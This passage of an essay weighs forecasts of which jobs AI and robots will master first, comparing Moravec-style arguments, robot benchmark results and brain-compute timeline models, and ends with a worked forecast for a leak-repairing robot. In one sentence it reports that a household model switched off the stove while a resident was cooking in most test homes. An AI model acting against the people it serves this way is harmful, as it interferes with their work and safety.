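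The forecast for software has also held up, since models now complete far longer programming tasks than they once did. But when Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate, none did it reliably. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but they often included positions that can't legally occur in chess.

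The results for art are mixed. Planned Obsolescence judged that AI could probably make a simple visual novel, a story game with choices, as good as the worst ones on sale. AI could not yet make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a respected one. In August, Planned Obsolescence still had no clear example of a coherent four-minute film made from a one-paragraph request, but expected one by the end of the year.

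AI has the fewest demonstrated results in management. The author could find no documented case of AI planning a child's birthday party from start to finish, and said that planning a wedding for a hundred guests was far beyond AI's abilities. Planning a wedding involves some of the same work as running a company, such as choosing between suppliers, negotiating, and changing the plan when someone drops out. Schaal mentions an experiment in which Anthropic let an AI system run an online shop, with mediocre results. Neither case refutes Erdil's claim that AI would make managers more productive. Refuting it would require measurements of managers who use AI.

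### How robots perform in unfamiliar places

The other half of the ranking depends on what robots can do, and impressive videos are a poor guide to that. In February, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed the evidence task by task for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. They excluded robots that people steer or that repeat a fixed routine.

| Stage reached by February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses; inspecting pipes and cables underwater |
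| Pilot projects | Delivering food; carrying passengers through large buildings |
| Works in the laboratory | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom; sorting parcels |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting keys; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals |

The bottom rows are the most relevant to plumbers and mechanics. In the best furniture-assembly demonstration Rivière and Denain found, a robot positions one type of plank while a person does all the screwing. Robots had plugged cables into ports on the outside of a computer, but none had attempted the whole job inside the case, where space is tight and the robot can see little. Working in a cupboard under a sink presents the same difficulties, plus corrosion and water.

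Most demonstrations also took place where the robot had trained. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) claims that no existing system can crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Rivière and Denain mention a robot that has made an omelette, so the unfamiliar kitchen is an important part of that claim.

Robots have since improved quickly at some household tasks. On 17 September the robot maker Figure published a test in 30 homes that its robots had never entered. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists three jobs: tidying a living room, folding and putting away towels, and making beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole job. The Chinese outlet 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%, and says the evaluation was blind. These are Figure's own numbers, and no outside researchers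 have reviewed them.

The start-up Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the company's robot folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%) in homes where it had not trained, a much higher rate on a narrower task. The company fixed the scoring rules beforehand, and a second annotator reviewed each grade. The test covered nine types of garment and left out socks, underwear and bras. The robot took about two and a quarter minutes per item.

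Laboratory robots have improved too, partly because language models now write their programs. In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents built on models such as GPT-6 Astra write control software for a pair of robot arms and revise it when it failed. The arms succeeded in 91.1% of attempts across eight tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a towel. That figure covers attempts made while the agents were still changing the code, so it isn't a separate test of the finished programs. After ten days, the agents had not produced a program that could plug in a network cable without a language model's help during the task.

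On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks, the method succeeded 84.8% of the time, compared with a reported 22.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone. Astra alone also did poorly in a simulated kitchen. *CAPEX* (2026) reports that it placed a mug under a coffee machine in 3 of 20 attempts, moved an object from a counter to a cabinet in 2 of 20, and never moved one from a drawer to a counter. With the paper's method added, it succeeded 6, 12 and 13 times on these tasks.

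Wang and colleagues' result complicates ranking tasks separately, because progress in programming, a recent human skill, is now producing progress in handling objects, a much older one. If that continues, AI may still master tasks in the same order, but with less delay between the early and late ones.

Scores in simulation vary too much to extrapolate from with confidence. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) claims a score of 71.3% on kitchen tasks that combine familiar skills in new ways, compared with 40.1% for the best rival. According to *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026), a different model succeeded in only 23.6% of 1,500 attempts across 50 tasks when the maintainer of the RoboCasa benchmark re-evaluated it. The model moved objects from the sink to the counter 97% of the time but turned off the stove only 13% of the time.

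Changing the home lowers scores even in simulation. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Google's model Gemma on household assistance in ten additional homes. Gemma passed 42.0% of the tasks in those homes, compared with 60.3% for the same tasks in the main house. In seven of eight homes, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

The overall score for Erdil's ranking is as follows.

| Kind of work | Erdil's forecast | Evidence by late 2026 |
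|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and research reasoning | Earlier | Strong for mathematics, weaker for other research |
| Software engineering | Earlier | Strong |
| Art without physical skill | Earlier | Mixed: short or simple work, little of high quality |
| Remote parts of management | Earlier | Little sign of AI running projects on its own |
| Mechanics and plumbers | Later | Supported: robots still can't assemble furniture |
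| Surgeons | Later | Not covered by these tests |

This is a respectable record, but the forecast was easier than it looks. By December 2024, language models were already writing programs and solving school mathematics problems, while robots were struggling with household chores. Someone who had never heard of Moravec could have written much the same list by assuming that AI would remain better at the tasks it already did well. Correctly predicting that AI would become better at one of its weak tasks than at one of its strong ones would have been stronger evidence for the theory.

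### Narayanan's case against the paradox

Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and check whether the two are negatively related. AI researchers instead cite tasks that they happen to find interesting. He divides tasks into four groups:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
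|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or share prices; deciphering lost scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks like those in the top left, and nobody remarks on it. Researchers rarely discuss the tasks in the bottom right because they make almost no progress on them. The other two groups get the attention: football because people show that it is possible, and web search because it is so useful.

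Suppose each group contains 100 tasks. Knowing that a task is easy for people then doesn't help predict whether it is easy for machines. But if everyone ignores the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both (the top left and bottom right groups), every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, and the paradox seems to hold without exception.

This is a good objection to the slogan, but it matters less for Erdil's use of the idea. He wants to know the order in which machines will learn tasks that people can do and machines can't. He can leave out tic-tac-toe and web search because machines already do them, and predicting share prices if people can't do it either. Narayanan's table doesn't show the order of the remaining tasks. It does mean that "easy for people" is a poor guide to that order, so Erdil's argument depends on his claim about evolution being right.

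Narayanan doubts that claim as well. Moravec had praised 1970s reasoning programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks by applying fixed rules. These programs did well in closed settings such as chess but broke down when they needed common sense. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning can't be separated from the much older abilities it builds on. If so, its recent origin doesn't make it easy for a machine that lacks those abilities.

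Narayanan's best evidence is computer vision, once a typical example of Moravec's paradox. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, sharply improved machines' ability to recognise objects. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but they had only recently begun to use the graphics processors that made the training practical. Anyone who predicted in 2011 that progress would be slow because vision has a long evolutionary history would have been wrong within two years. Narayanan warns that a breakthrough in robotics could come just as suddenly, although he expects any new ability to take a long time to spread through the economy.

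He concludes that the paradox has no predictive power. That seems too strong for Erdil's version, which listed kinds of work in advance and has mostly been right about their order so far. But a single list that also matched existing trends is weak evidence, and another theory would have produced nearly the same list.

### Does progress follow data and feedback instead?

Mineault and colleagues argue that AI progresses quickly where researchers have plentiful data and clear measures of success, and stalls where they don't. Narayanan suggests something similar about feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but nobody can immediately and accurately tell a machine which of a million legal arguments are good.

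Both explanations account for most of Erdil's list. Mathematics and programming are recent skills, and a computer can check a proof or run a program. Plumbing relies on old skills, and robots have very few recordings of it to learn from. To test one explanation against the other, a forecaster needs tasks for which they lead to different predictions.

| | Plentiful data or quick feedback | Little of either |
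|---|---|---|
| **Old skill** | Recognising faces and objects: machines do well | Feeling for a pipe out of sight: machines do badly |
| **Recent skill** | Proving theorems, programming: machines do well | Planning a wedding: machines can't yet do it |

In this small sample, the availability of data and feedback predicts whether machines can do a task, but the task's evolutionary age doesn't. Vision is ancient and natural selection has favoured it strongly, but machines learned to recognise objects once they had enough labelled pictures and computing power. Wedding planning depends on recent skills, but few people record how they do it, and planners find out only months later whether their choices were good. Speech recognition is weaker evidence because hearing is old and language is recent.

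The table that Mineault and colleagues adapted from earlier work shows a similar pattern. It lists visual perception, face recognition and hearing among the abilities that AI has mastered, and planning, logical reasoning and movement among those with partial progress. Touch, social reasoning and emotional intelligence are in the lowest group. But that group is labelled "rarely explored", so the table partly reflects what researchers have chosen to work on. Researchers may also collect data and build tests for a task because it already looks solvable. In that case, the tasks AI does well would have more data even though the data hadn't caused the success.

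An experiment that changes only the amount of data avoids this problem, and two robot companies have run such experiments. Sunday trained a series of models on different amounts of recorded human activity, then gave each the same further training in folding clothes. With no recordings, the robot succeeded 96% of the time in conditions covered by the further training but 14% of the time in other conditions. Success in those other conditions rose to 90% with 12% of the recordings and to 100% with all of them. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the true failure rate with all the recordings could still be up to about 6%.

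Figure's experiment had a similar result. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that a model trained with Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 56% of the household jobs, against 9% for a model trained without it. Figure kept the task-specific data and the other training conditions the same. It collects the videos of human behaviour through a phone app, and according to its *Introducing Index*, users upload 30 minutes of video every second. At that rate, the dataset would grow by about 43,000 hours a day.

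These are company tests of simple chores, but they show that more data can greatly improve an evolutionarily old skill without a new algorithm. Folding clothes in a stranger's home now looks closer to solved than planning a wedding, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the evolutionary age of these skills.

Erdil could reply that his version already includes data, and that developers are using it to compensate for a worse algorithm. He would then have to show that the older a skill is, the more data machines need relative to people. The evidence so far doesn't clearly show this. Language evolved recently, yet language models read thousands of times as many words as a child hears, while the largest robot dataset described earlier covers only about two lifetimes. But the comparison isn't fair, because language models know far more than a child and robots still do less with their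 hands.

Neither explanation accounts for why robots navigate much better than they grasp. Animals moved around long before any of them had hands, so evolutionary age should make navigation the harder skill. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference to tolerance for error, since a robot can be ten centimetres off course as it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Simulated practice also carries over better to navigation, where contact forces matter less. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) similarly contrasts sprinting and boxing with doing the laundry.

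A forecaster assessing a pre-emergence task should therefore give more weight to whether machines can get enough relevant data, how quickly a failed attempt becomes apparent, and how large an error the task allows. Evolutionary history is more useful when tasks look alike on these points, or when nobody knows how much data would be enough. Sink repair does poorly on almost every count because the skills are evolutionarily old, recordings are scarce, and a slightly crooked thread leaks. But anyone can see within minutes whether the leak has stopped.

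## How earlier brain-based forecasts turned out

Since the 1970s, researchers have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AI will reach human level. Each forecast combines a claim about when machines will reach a certain amount of computation with a claim that this amount is enough. Many of the hardware dates have passed, so we can check them. It is much harder to check whether the amount is enough, and a forecaster can be right about the hardware but wrong about what people will be able to do with it.

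### Moravec's changing dates

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts how his forecasts changed over three decades. In the early 1970s, he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and estimated that the brain performs 10^12 operations per second. Most AI researchers considered the figure far too pessimistic.

Moravec later based his estimate on the retina, whose circuits scientists understand unusually well, and explained the calculation in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998). The optic nerve carries about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina updates them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times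 the volume of the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13.

| Year | Brain's speed (operations per second) | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories receive | About 2000 |
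| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The dates in the top and bottom rows differ by about 46 years, mostly because the assumed budgets differ. Moravec had found that the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, raising the brain estimate a hundredfold delays the date by ten years, while cutting the budget from about $3 billion to $1,000 delays it by more than thirty. He had assumed that someone would pay for a very large machine, but nobody did. The computers that AI researchers used stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990 because budgets shrank as fast as prices.

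The 1988 hardware forecast was good. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured their combined speed at over 10^13 operations per second. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) dates this milestone to 2008, which seems four years too late.

Yudkowsky also treats 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, and so counts the forecast as a failure. That is a harsh reading, since the passage in *Mind Children* gives 2010 as the date for the hardware, and a heading in the book puts "human equivalence" forty years ahead, in 2028. Moravec's later writing also separates the hardware from human-level AI. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he expected cheap machines to have the required power in the 2020s, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected human-level robots by 2040. Neither 2028 nor 2040 has arrived.

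In *Rise of the Robots* he also expected robots with roughly the intelligence of a lizard to be doing simple chores by 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale by then, but no general household robot was. In 2026, Figure's robots still failed at many of their jobs in unfamiliar homes.

### Kurzweil's $1,000 computer

According to Yudkowsky, Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching the brain would take 2 × 10^16 operations per second, 200 times Moravec's last estimate, and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. No $1,000 computer reached it that year. Even the fastest consumer graphics card, which cost about $1,600, performed a little under 10^14 FLOP/s in standard arithmetic, or several times more in the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems often use.

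Kurzweil's better-known 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029 used an estimate of about 10^16 calculations per second for the brain. If AI reaches human level that year, it will probably have been trained in data centres costing billions of dollars, so the date could turn out right even though the price of computing didn't fall as he expected.

In 1999, when he was nineteen, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself to far beyond human level. He now counts that forecast among the failures of the biological approach.

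### Cotra's biological anchors

The most detailed forecast of this kind is Cotra (2020), *Draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, though its conclusions were not yet the organisation's official view. She estimated when a developer would be able to afford the compute to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike Moravec, who counted only the compute needed to run a mind, Cotra counted the far larger amount needed to train one.

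She began with the compute that training would take using 2020 algorithms. She then estimated how fast developers' spending would grow, how fast chips would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. The forecast date was when a developer could afford enough compute for the training.

Nobody knew the requirement, so she used several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, much like Erdil's lifetime estimate. The highest is the computation in all of animal evolution. Between them are estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as the brain. She took the brain's speed from work by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith.

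The estimates for a brain-sized network depend on its "horizon", which is how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Yudkowsky's summary of the report uses a figure of 10^13 rounds of training. If the network runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and each round covers one second of activity, training takes 10^28 FLOP. If each round covers an hour, the total is 3.6 × 10^31 FLOP, and if it covers a year, about 3 × 10^35. These round numbers illustrate the method and are not Cotra's own estimates.

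According to Epoch AI, Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Scott Alexander, in his early Astral Codex Ten review *Biological Anchors*, gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036, and says her median had since moved to about 2040.

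The estimate of algorithmic progress later proved the weakest part of the model. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on it than on any other part. Her main source was an experiment by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved roughly every 16 months.

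Cotra assumed a slower rate, with the requirement halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a score on an image test, but not at transformative AI, because nobody has built it yet. She also thought progress might have to come separately in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to want a different adjustment, some of them in the opposite direction.

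### Davidson's revision and Crox's report card

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI systems that speed up AI research. He estimated that full human-level AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so a developer with twice the compute and an algorithm that needs half as much has four times the effective compute. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander reports that Davidson expected AI to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them in about three years. Including AI's contribution to research moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

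In February 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with measurements by Epoch AI. A year later, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten used that comparison to assess Cotra as well. It reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Crox's summary of Davidson's model shows a wider gap, with about 2.5-fold growth expected and about 12-fold measured.

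By Alexander's figures, physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold a year. Cotra and Davidson had expected the two combined to grow 3.6-fold a year, which is coincidentally the same number. They expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year, which leaves roughly 2.8-fold growth for physical compute. They therefore underestimated annual growth by a factor of 1.3 for compute and 2.3 for algorithms, so algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. They were close on spending and chip prices but did not account for training runs getting longer.

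Cotra's caution explains only part of the mistake. Halving every 16 months means a 1.7-fold improvement a year, so her estimate would still have been far too low if she had used the experiment's result unchanged. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

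Small differences in annual growth have a large effect over many years. Alexander describes the distance in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering that distance takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model puts human-level AI in 2030 when given Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox, who used the online version of the model, also lowered its estimate of the compute that human-level AI would need from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, a factor of 5,000. He based the lower figure on his judgment that the systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work in AI research, and on Davidson's own assumptions about how automation increases with compute. The online version gives 2040 with its original inputs.

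| Inputs | Year of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original growth and requirement | 2040 |
| Measured growth, original requirement | Late 2034 |
| Original growth, lower requirement | 2032 |
| Measured growth and lower requirement | Late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for growth to slow as training became more expensive. His headline date of 2030 is an average over scenarios that range from 2026 to 2035.

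Correcting the growth rates therefore moves the date by about five or six years, and the forecast reaches 2030 only with the lower requirement as well. Crox based that requirement on a judgement about how much work existing AI systems could do, not on the brain, and he admitted that the judgement was hard to support with data. The 2030 date is partly an extrapolation from current abilities, which a forecaster can't make for a task that no system can do at all.

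### Did one parameter fail, or the whole method?

Alexander concludes that the structure of Cotra's forecast was sound. AI improved because developers used more compute, better algorithms acted like a multiplier on that compute, and no new paradigm replaced deep learning. He thinks that correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to current opinion. Crox's calculation suggests that a somewhat larger gap would remain, at least for Davidson's version.

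Alexander thinks the odd anchors made little difference because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. A model with only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date. He admits this may be because the method worked or because Cotra was lucky.

Critics of his verdict reply that averaging can't create knowledge. When several methods measure the same thing with random error, their average is usually more accurate than any one of them. In a calculation with five inputs that are each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. But if the forecaster has no idea how to estimate one of the inputs, careful work on the other four doesn't help. Nematode worms contribute more than 90% of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor, and these critics doubt that the worms'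 computation has any bearing on how hard it is to build a mind. They argue that if a method produces one estimate like that, we should trust its more reasonable-looking estimates less.

The critics' objection is fair when applied to the anchors, because nobody had any measurements of the compute requirement. It applies less to the rest of the model. Spending and chip prices are ordinary economic quantities, and Cotra forecast them well. Algorithmic progress is also measurable, although her estimate of it was poor. One forecaster who put his own best guesses into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time recalls getting a median of about 2030. People could use the spreadsheet to see which inputs they disagreed about, but not to find out who was right.

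Other critics had noticed the weak input early. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image recognition, though his main complaint was that the model assumed Moore's law would continue. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. He also criticised her for using single values for such inputs instead of ranges. This made her forecast look more certain than it was and left less than a 10% chance for dates as early as those many forecasters now favour.

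It is too soon to call the 2050 median wrong, though. Alexander compares it with what forecasters believed in early 2026, which could also be wrong. The evidence so far shows that Cotra underestimated growth, but it doesn't show that transformative AI will arrive before 2050.

### Do brains and machines use computation alike?

Yudkowsky wrote part of his essay as an invented dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, an anonymous person who counts the computation in evolution, and Open Philanthropy. He likens forecasting AI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We can see that this is absurd because we know how differently nerve cells and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that forecasts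 based on computation seem reasonable only because we don't know the details.

He points out that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel, whereas a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate slow parallel ones, but the reverse isn't always possible. He adds that nerve cells are noisy and that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the theoretical minimum for its computation. He is confident that someone who really understood intelligence could match the brain with fewer operations per second.

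Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs given that knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the available computing power. He compares them to someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers the power analogy. He would take the brain's 20 watts seriously as a benchmark if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and begun to succeed at vision and speech as its power consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thinks all of this is roughly true of computation. He also sees more reason to expect engineers to match the brain's use of computation than its use of energy.

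Yudkowsky disputes the comparison with small animals. He argues that if engineers could easily use as much computation as an animal has, supercomputers should match a spider's agility and vision. Moravec's forecast of lizard-like household robots supports Yudkowsky, because it did not come true. But Moravec also recounts that when robotics researchers got computers a hundred times faster in the 1990s, their robots began driving long distances, which had been impossible before. This supports Karnofsky. The extra compute clearly helped, but not enough to produce an animal's abilities by the time Moravec had forecast.

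Karnofsky's main reply, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, is that the method gives a rough upper limit rather than a best guess. By the time developers can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, they will probably have done that or found something cheaper. Cotra had made the same point in her report. She expected her model to be too optimistic about the next few years, because data and testing would cause delays, and too pessimistic about dates as late as 2075, because by then someone would probably have found a completely different approach. She still treated her median as a central estimate because she thought these errors might roughly balance.

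Yudkowsky doubts even the upper limit. In 2021 he expected that scaling up the exact GPT design would stop bringing improvements at about the level he expected GPT-4 to reach. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but they also use training methods that GPT-3 did not, and many now compute for longer before they answer. Both his critics and his supporters can therefore cite the outcome as evidence. Alexander doesn't regard longer computation as the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted. Others point out that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. They conclude that something other than bigger training runs must explain much of the progress.

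Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", the joke that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median fits it exactly. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't follow the rule closely and that his own median was forty years away. Moravec's forecasts, which were for 10, 20, 40 and 32 years ahead, don't follow it either.

### Is the brain figure the right threshold?

The clearest evidence comes from thresholds that machines have already passed. Supercomputers passed Moravec's 10^13 operations per second by 2004, and his later figure of 10^14 soon afterwards. Training runs have also passed Erdil's lifetime estimate. Human-level AI didn't follow, so this much computation was not enough with the algorithms available at the time.

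That doesn't prove them wrong as estimates of what a brain does. Moravec notes that robotics researchers had no access to the supercomputers of the early 2000s, and Erdil attributes the shortfall to missing algorithms. Both explanations are reasonable, but a forecaster who accepts them has to predict more than compute.

The higher anchors are still untested. Alexander rules out the shortest horizon because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet are still not human-level. He thinks a horizon of years is probably unnecessary too, since most long projects can be split into shorter ones. He also says Cotra's anchors fit how far AI still seems to be from human level, but this is only an impression.

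Even the arrival of human-level AI might not settle whether an anchor was right. If developers build it with far less compute than the anchor specifies, the anchor was a bad central estimate but could still have been a correct upper limit. To refute it as an upper limit, developers would have to use that much compute and still fail to build human-level AI.

Karnofsky thinks the record already counts in the method's favour. When he wrote his reply, he expected transformative AI around 2060, which would make Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressively close, especially compared with the common view that no such AI was in sight. But this judges one forecast by another, and if human-level AI is still a century away, Moravec was badly wrong.

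### What the record implies for a single task

These forecasters were mainly trying to predict when AI would reach human level in general, but a single task can require far less computation than the whole brain performs. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a computer performing 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought this supported his estimate, because it seemed plausible to him that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he made that comparison after the match, and a tenth or a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible. Nobody knows how to estimate in advance what fraction of the brain's computation a task such as repairing a sink requires.

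The forecast for household robots shows that the same method can also be too optimistic. Moravec expected robots to do chores thirty years before they reached human level, because chores need only part of a human mind. Computers kept getting faster, but the robots lacked training data and adequate algorithms. For physical tasks, a forecaster should therefore treat the date when enough compute becomes available as the earliest plausible date, not the most likely one, unless someone finds a method that needs much less compute.

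A forecaster also needs a rate of algorithmic progress for the task in question. Cotra took hers from image recognition and was wrong about language models, and a rate from language models could be just as misleading for robots. If a task needs a thousand times more effective compute than developers now use on it, reaching that level would take about three years at 10.7-fold annual growth and more than five at 3.6-fold. If nobody has measured progress on a similar task, it would be better to give both dates than to pick one.

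A lack of data could delay a task even when compute is plentiful, and Cotra's model mostly leaves data out. In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, one reader argued that money could solve this problem, because a company that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend another billion to pay 2,000 professionals for five years. If those professionals were plumbers wearing cameras for 2,000 hours a year, they would record 20 million hours of work in that time, twenty times as much video as Dyna Robotics used. Another reader objected that people tend to cite the kinds of data that are easy to buy, and that nobody knows what data the harder tasks require.

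## A worked forecast, and how to revise it

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that, by the end of 2031, a robot will be able to find and repair a leaking pipe without human help in a house it has never entered. As of October 2026, no one seems to have publicly demonstrated the whole job, though a company could have done so privately. Existing machines can do parts of it. *Soft Robot Navigates Complex Branching Pipelines* (Nandi, 2026) describes SPPIRO, a soft robot that travels through branching pipes to inspect them. A newsletter from the robot maker Lucid Bots has a headline about tiny robots that detect and fix leaks from inside water pipes, but the text below it mentions only detection.

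The probabilities in the worked forecast are meant to illustrate the method. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

### Defining success

When Epoch AI assessed robots task by task, it looked at reliability, speed relative to a person, cost, and how well the skill transferred to new places and objects. A definition of success should specify all four in advance. Here, the robot passes if it repairs at least 50 of 100 leaks, each in a different unfamiliar house, within four hours and for no more than a plumber would charge. It gets the customer's description of the problem and a van full of standard parts. Each repaired joint must stay dry for 24 hours, nobody may steer or advise the robot, and people independent of the manufacturer run the test.

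The ban on help excludes much current practice. Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco, but CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that technicians supervise them remotely and mostly decide where they vacuum. The requirement of 50 repairs prevents a single lucky success on video from counting. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* points out that it is much easier to build a robot that does a task once than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years.

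For each failed attempt, testers should also record whether the robot found the leak, shut off the water, removed the old part and fitted the new one. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework, similarly measures partial progress with a "Q-score", which its *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the share of a task's sub-goals that the robot completes. The 2025 winner, Robot Learning Collective, reported a Q-score of 26%. The top team completed whole tasks only 12.4% of the time, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*.

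The task passes most of the checks for relying on the brain comparison. People can do it, no robot is known to have done it, and a robot's ability to crawl along a pipe is little evidence that it can loosen a nut. But household robots are improving at chores that need some of the same skills, so the forecaster can also use that trend, though it is weak evidence.

### Compute, practice and recordings

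Erdil compares the brain's speed, some 10^15 FLOP/s, with that of one Nvidia H100, a chip that developers use to train and run AI systems. If directing the repair takes as much computation as the whole brain performs, one such chip could supply about enough. At the ends of his range for the brain, 10^14 and 10^16 FLOP/s, the robot would need a tenth of a chip or ten chips. The robot could carry the hardware or connect to a data centre, so runtime compute is unlikely to be the obstacle.

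To estimate training compute, the forecaster can add an apprenticeship to the lifetime estimate. If the apprenticeship takes 8,000 hours (four years of full-time work), or 2.9 × 10^7 seconds, it adds about 3 × 10^22 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 3% of the 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime. The addition is unnecessary if the apprentice finishes before turning thirty, because the lifetime estimate already covers those years. Even if the brain is ten times faster than Erdil's central figure, the total is far below the compute used to train Grok 4.

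The data fall much further short, since nobody has announced a collection of robot plumbing data close to 8,000 hours. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Past Events* reports that the 2025 challenge supplied a little over 1,200 hours of remote-controlled demonstrations. These took place in simulation and covered 50 household tasks, with about 24 hours for each.

Companies have started to collect recordings of the trade. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reported that the firm HUMXN would pay for plumbing repairs for people who let in a worker wearing recording equipment. Four plumbers could record 8,000 hours, the length of an apprenticeship, in a year. A robot may need far more than an apprentice does, since Dyna's model failed to turn a key after training on 100,000 hours of video. But even if it needed a hundred times as many hours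 as an apprentice, 400 plumbers could record them in a year. Recording touch is harder, such as how a thread feels when it starts to cross.

### From the search estimate to a probability

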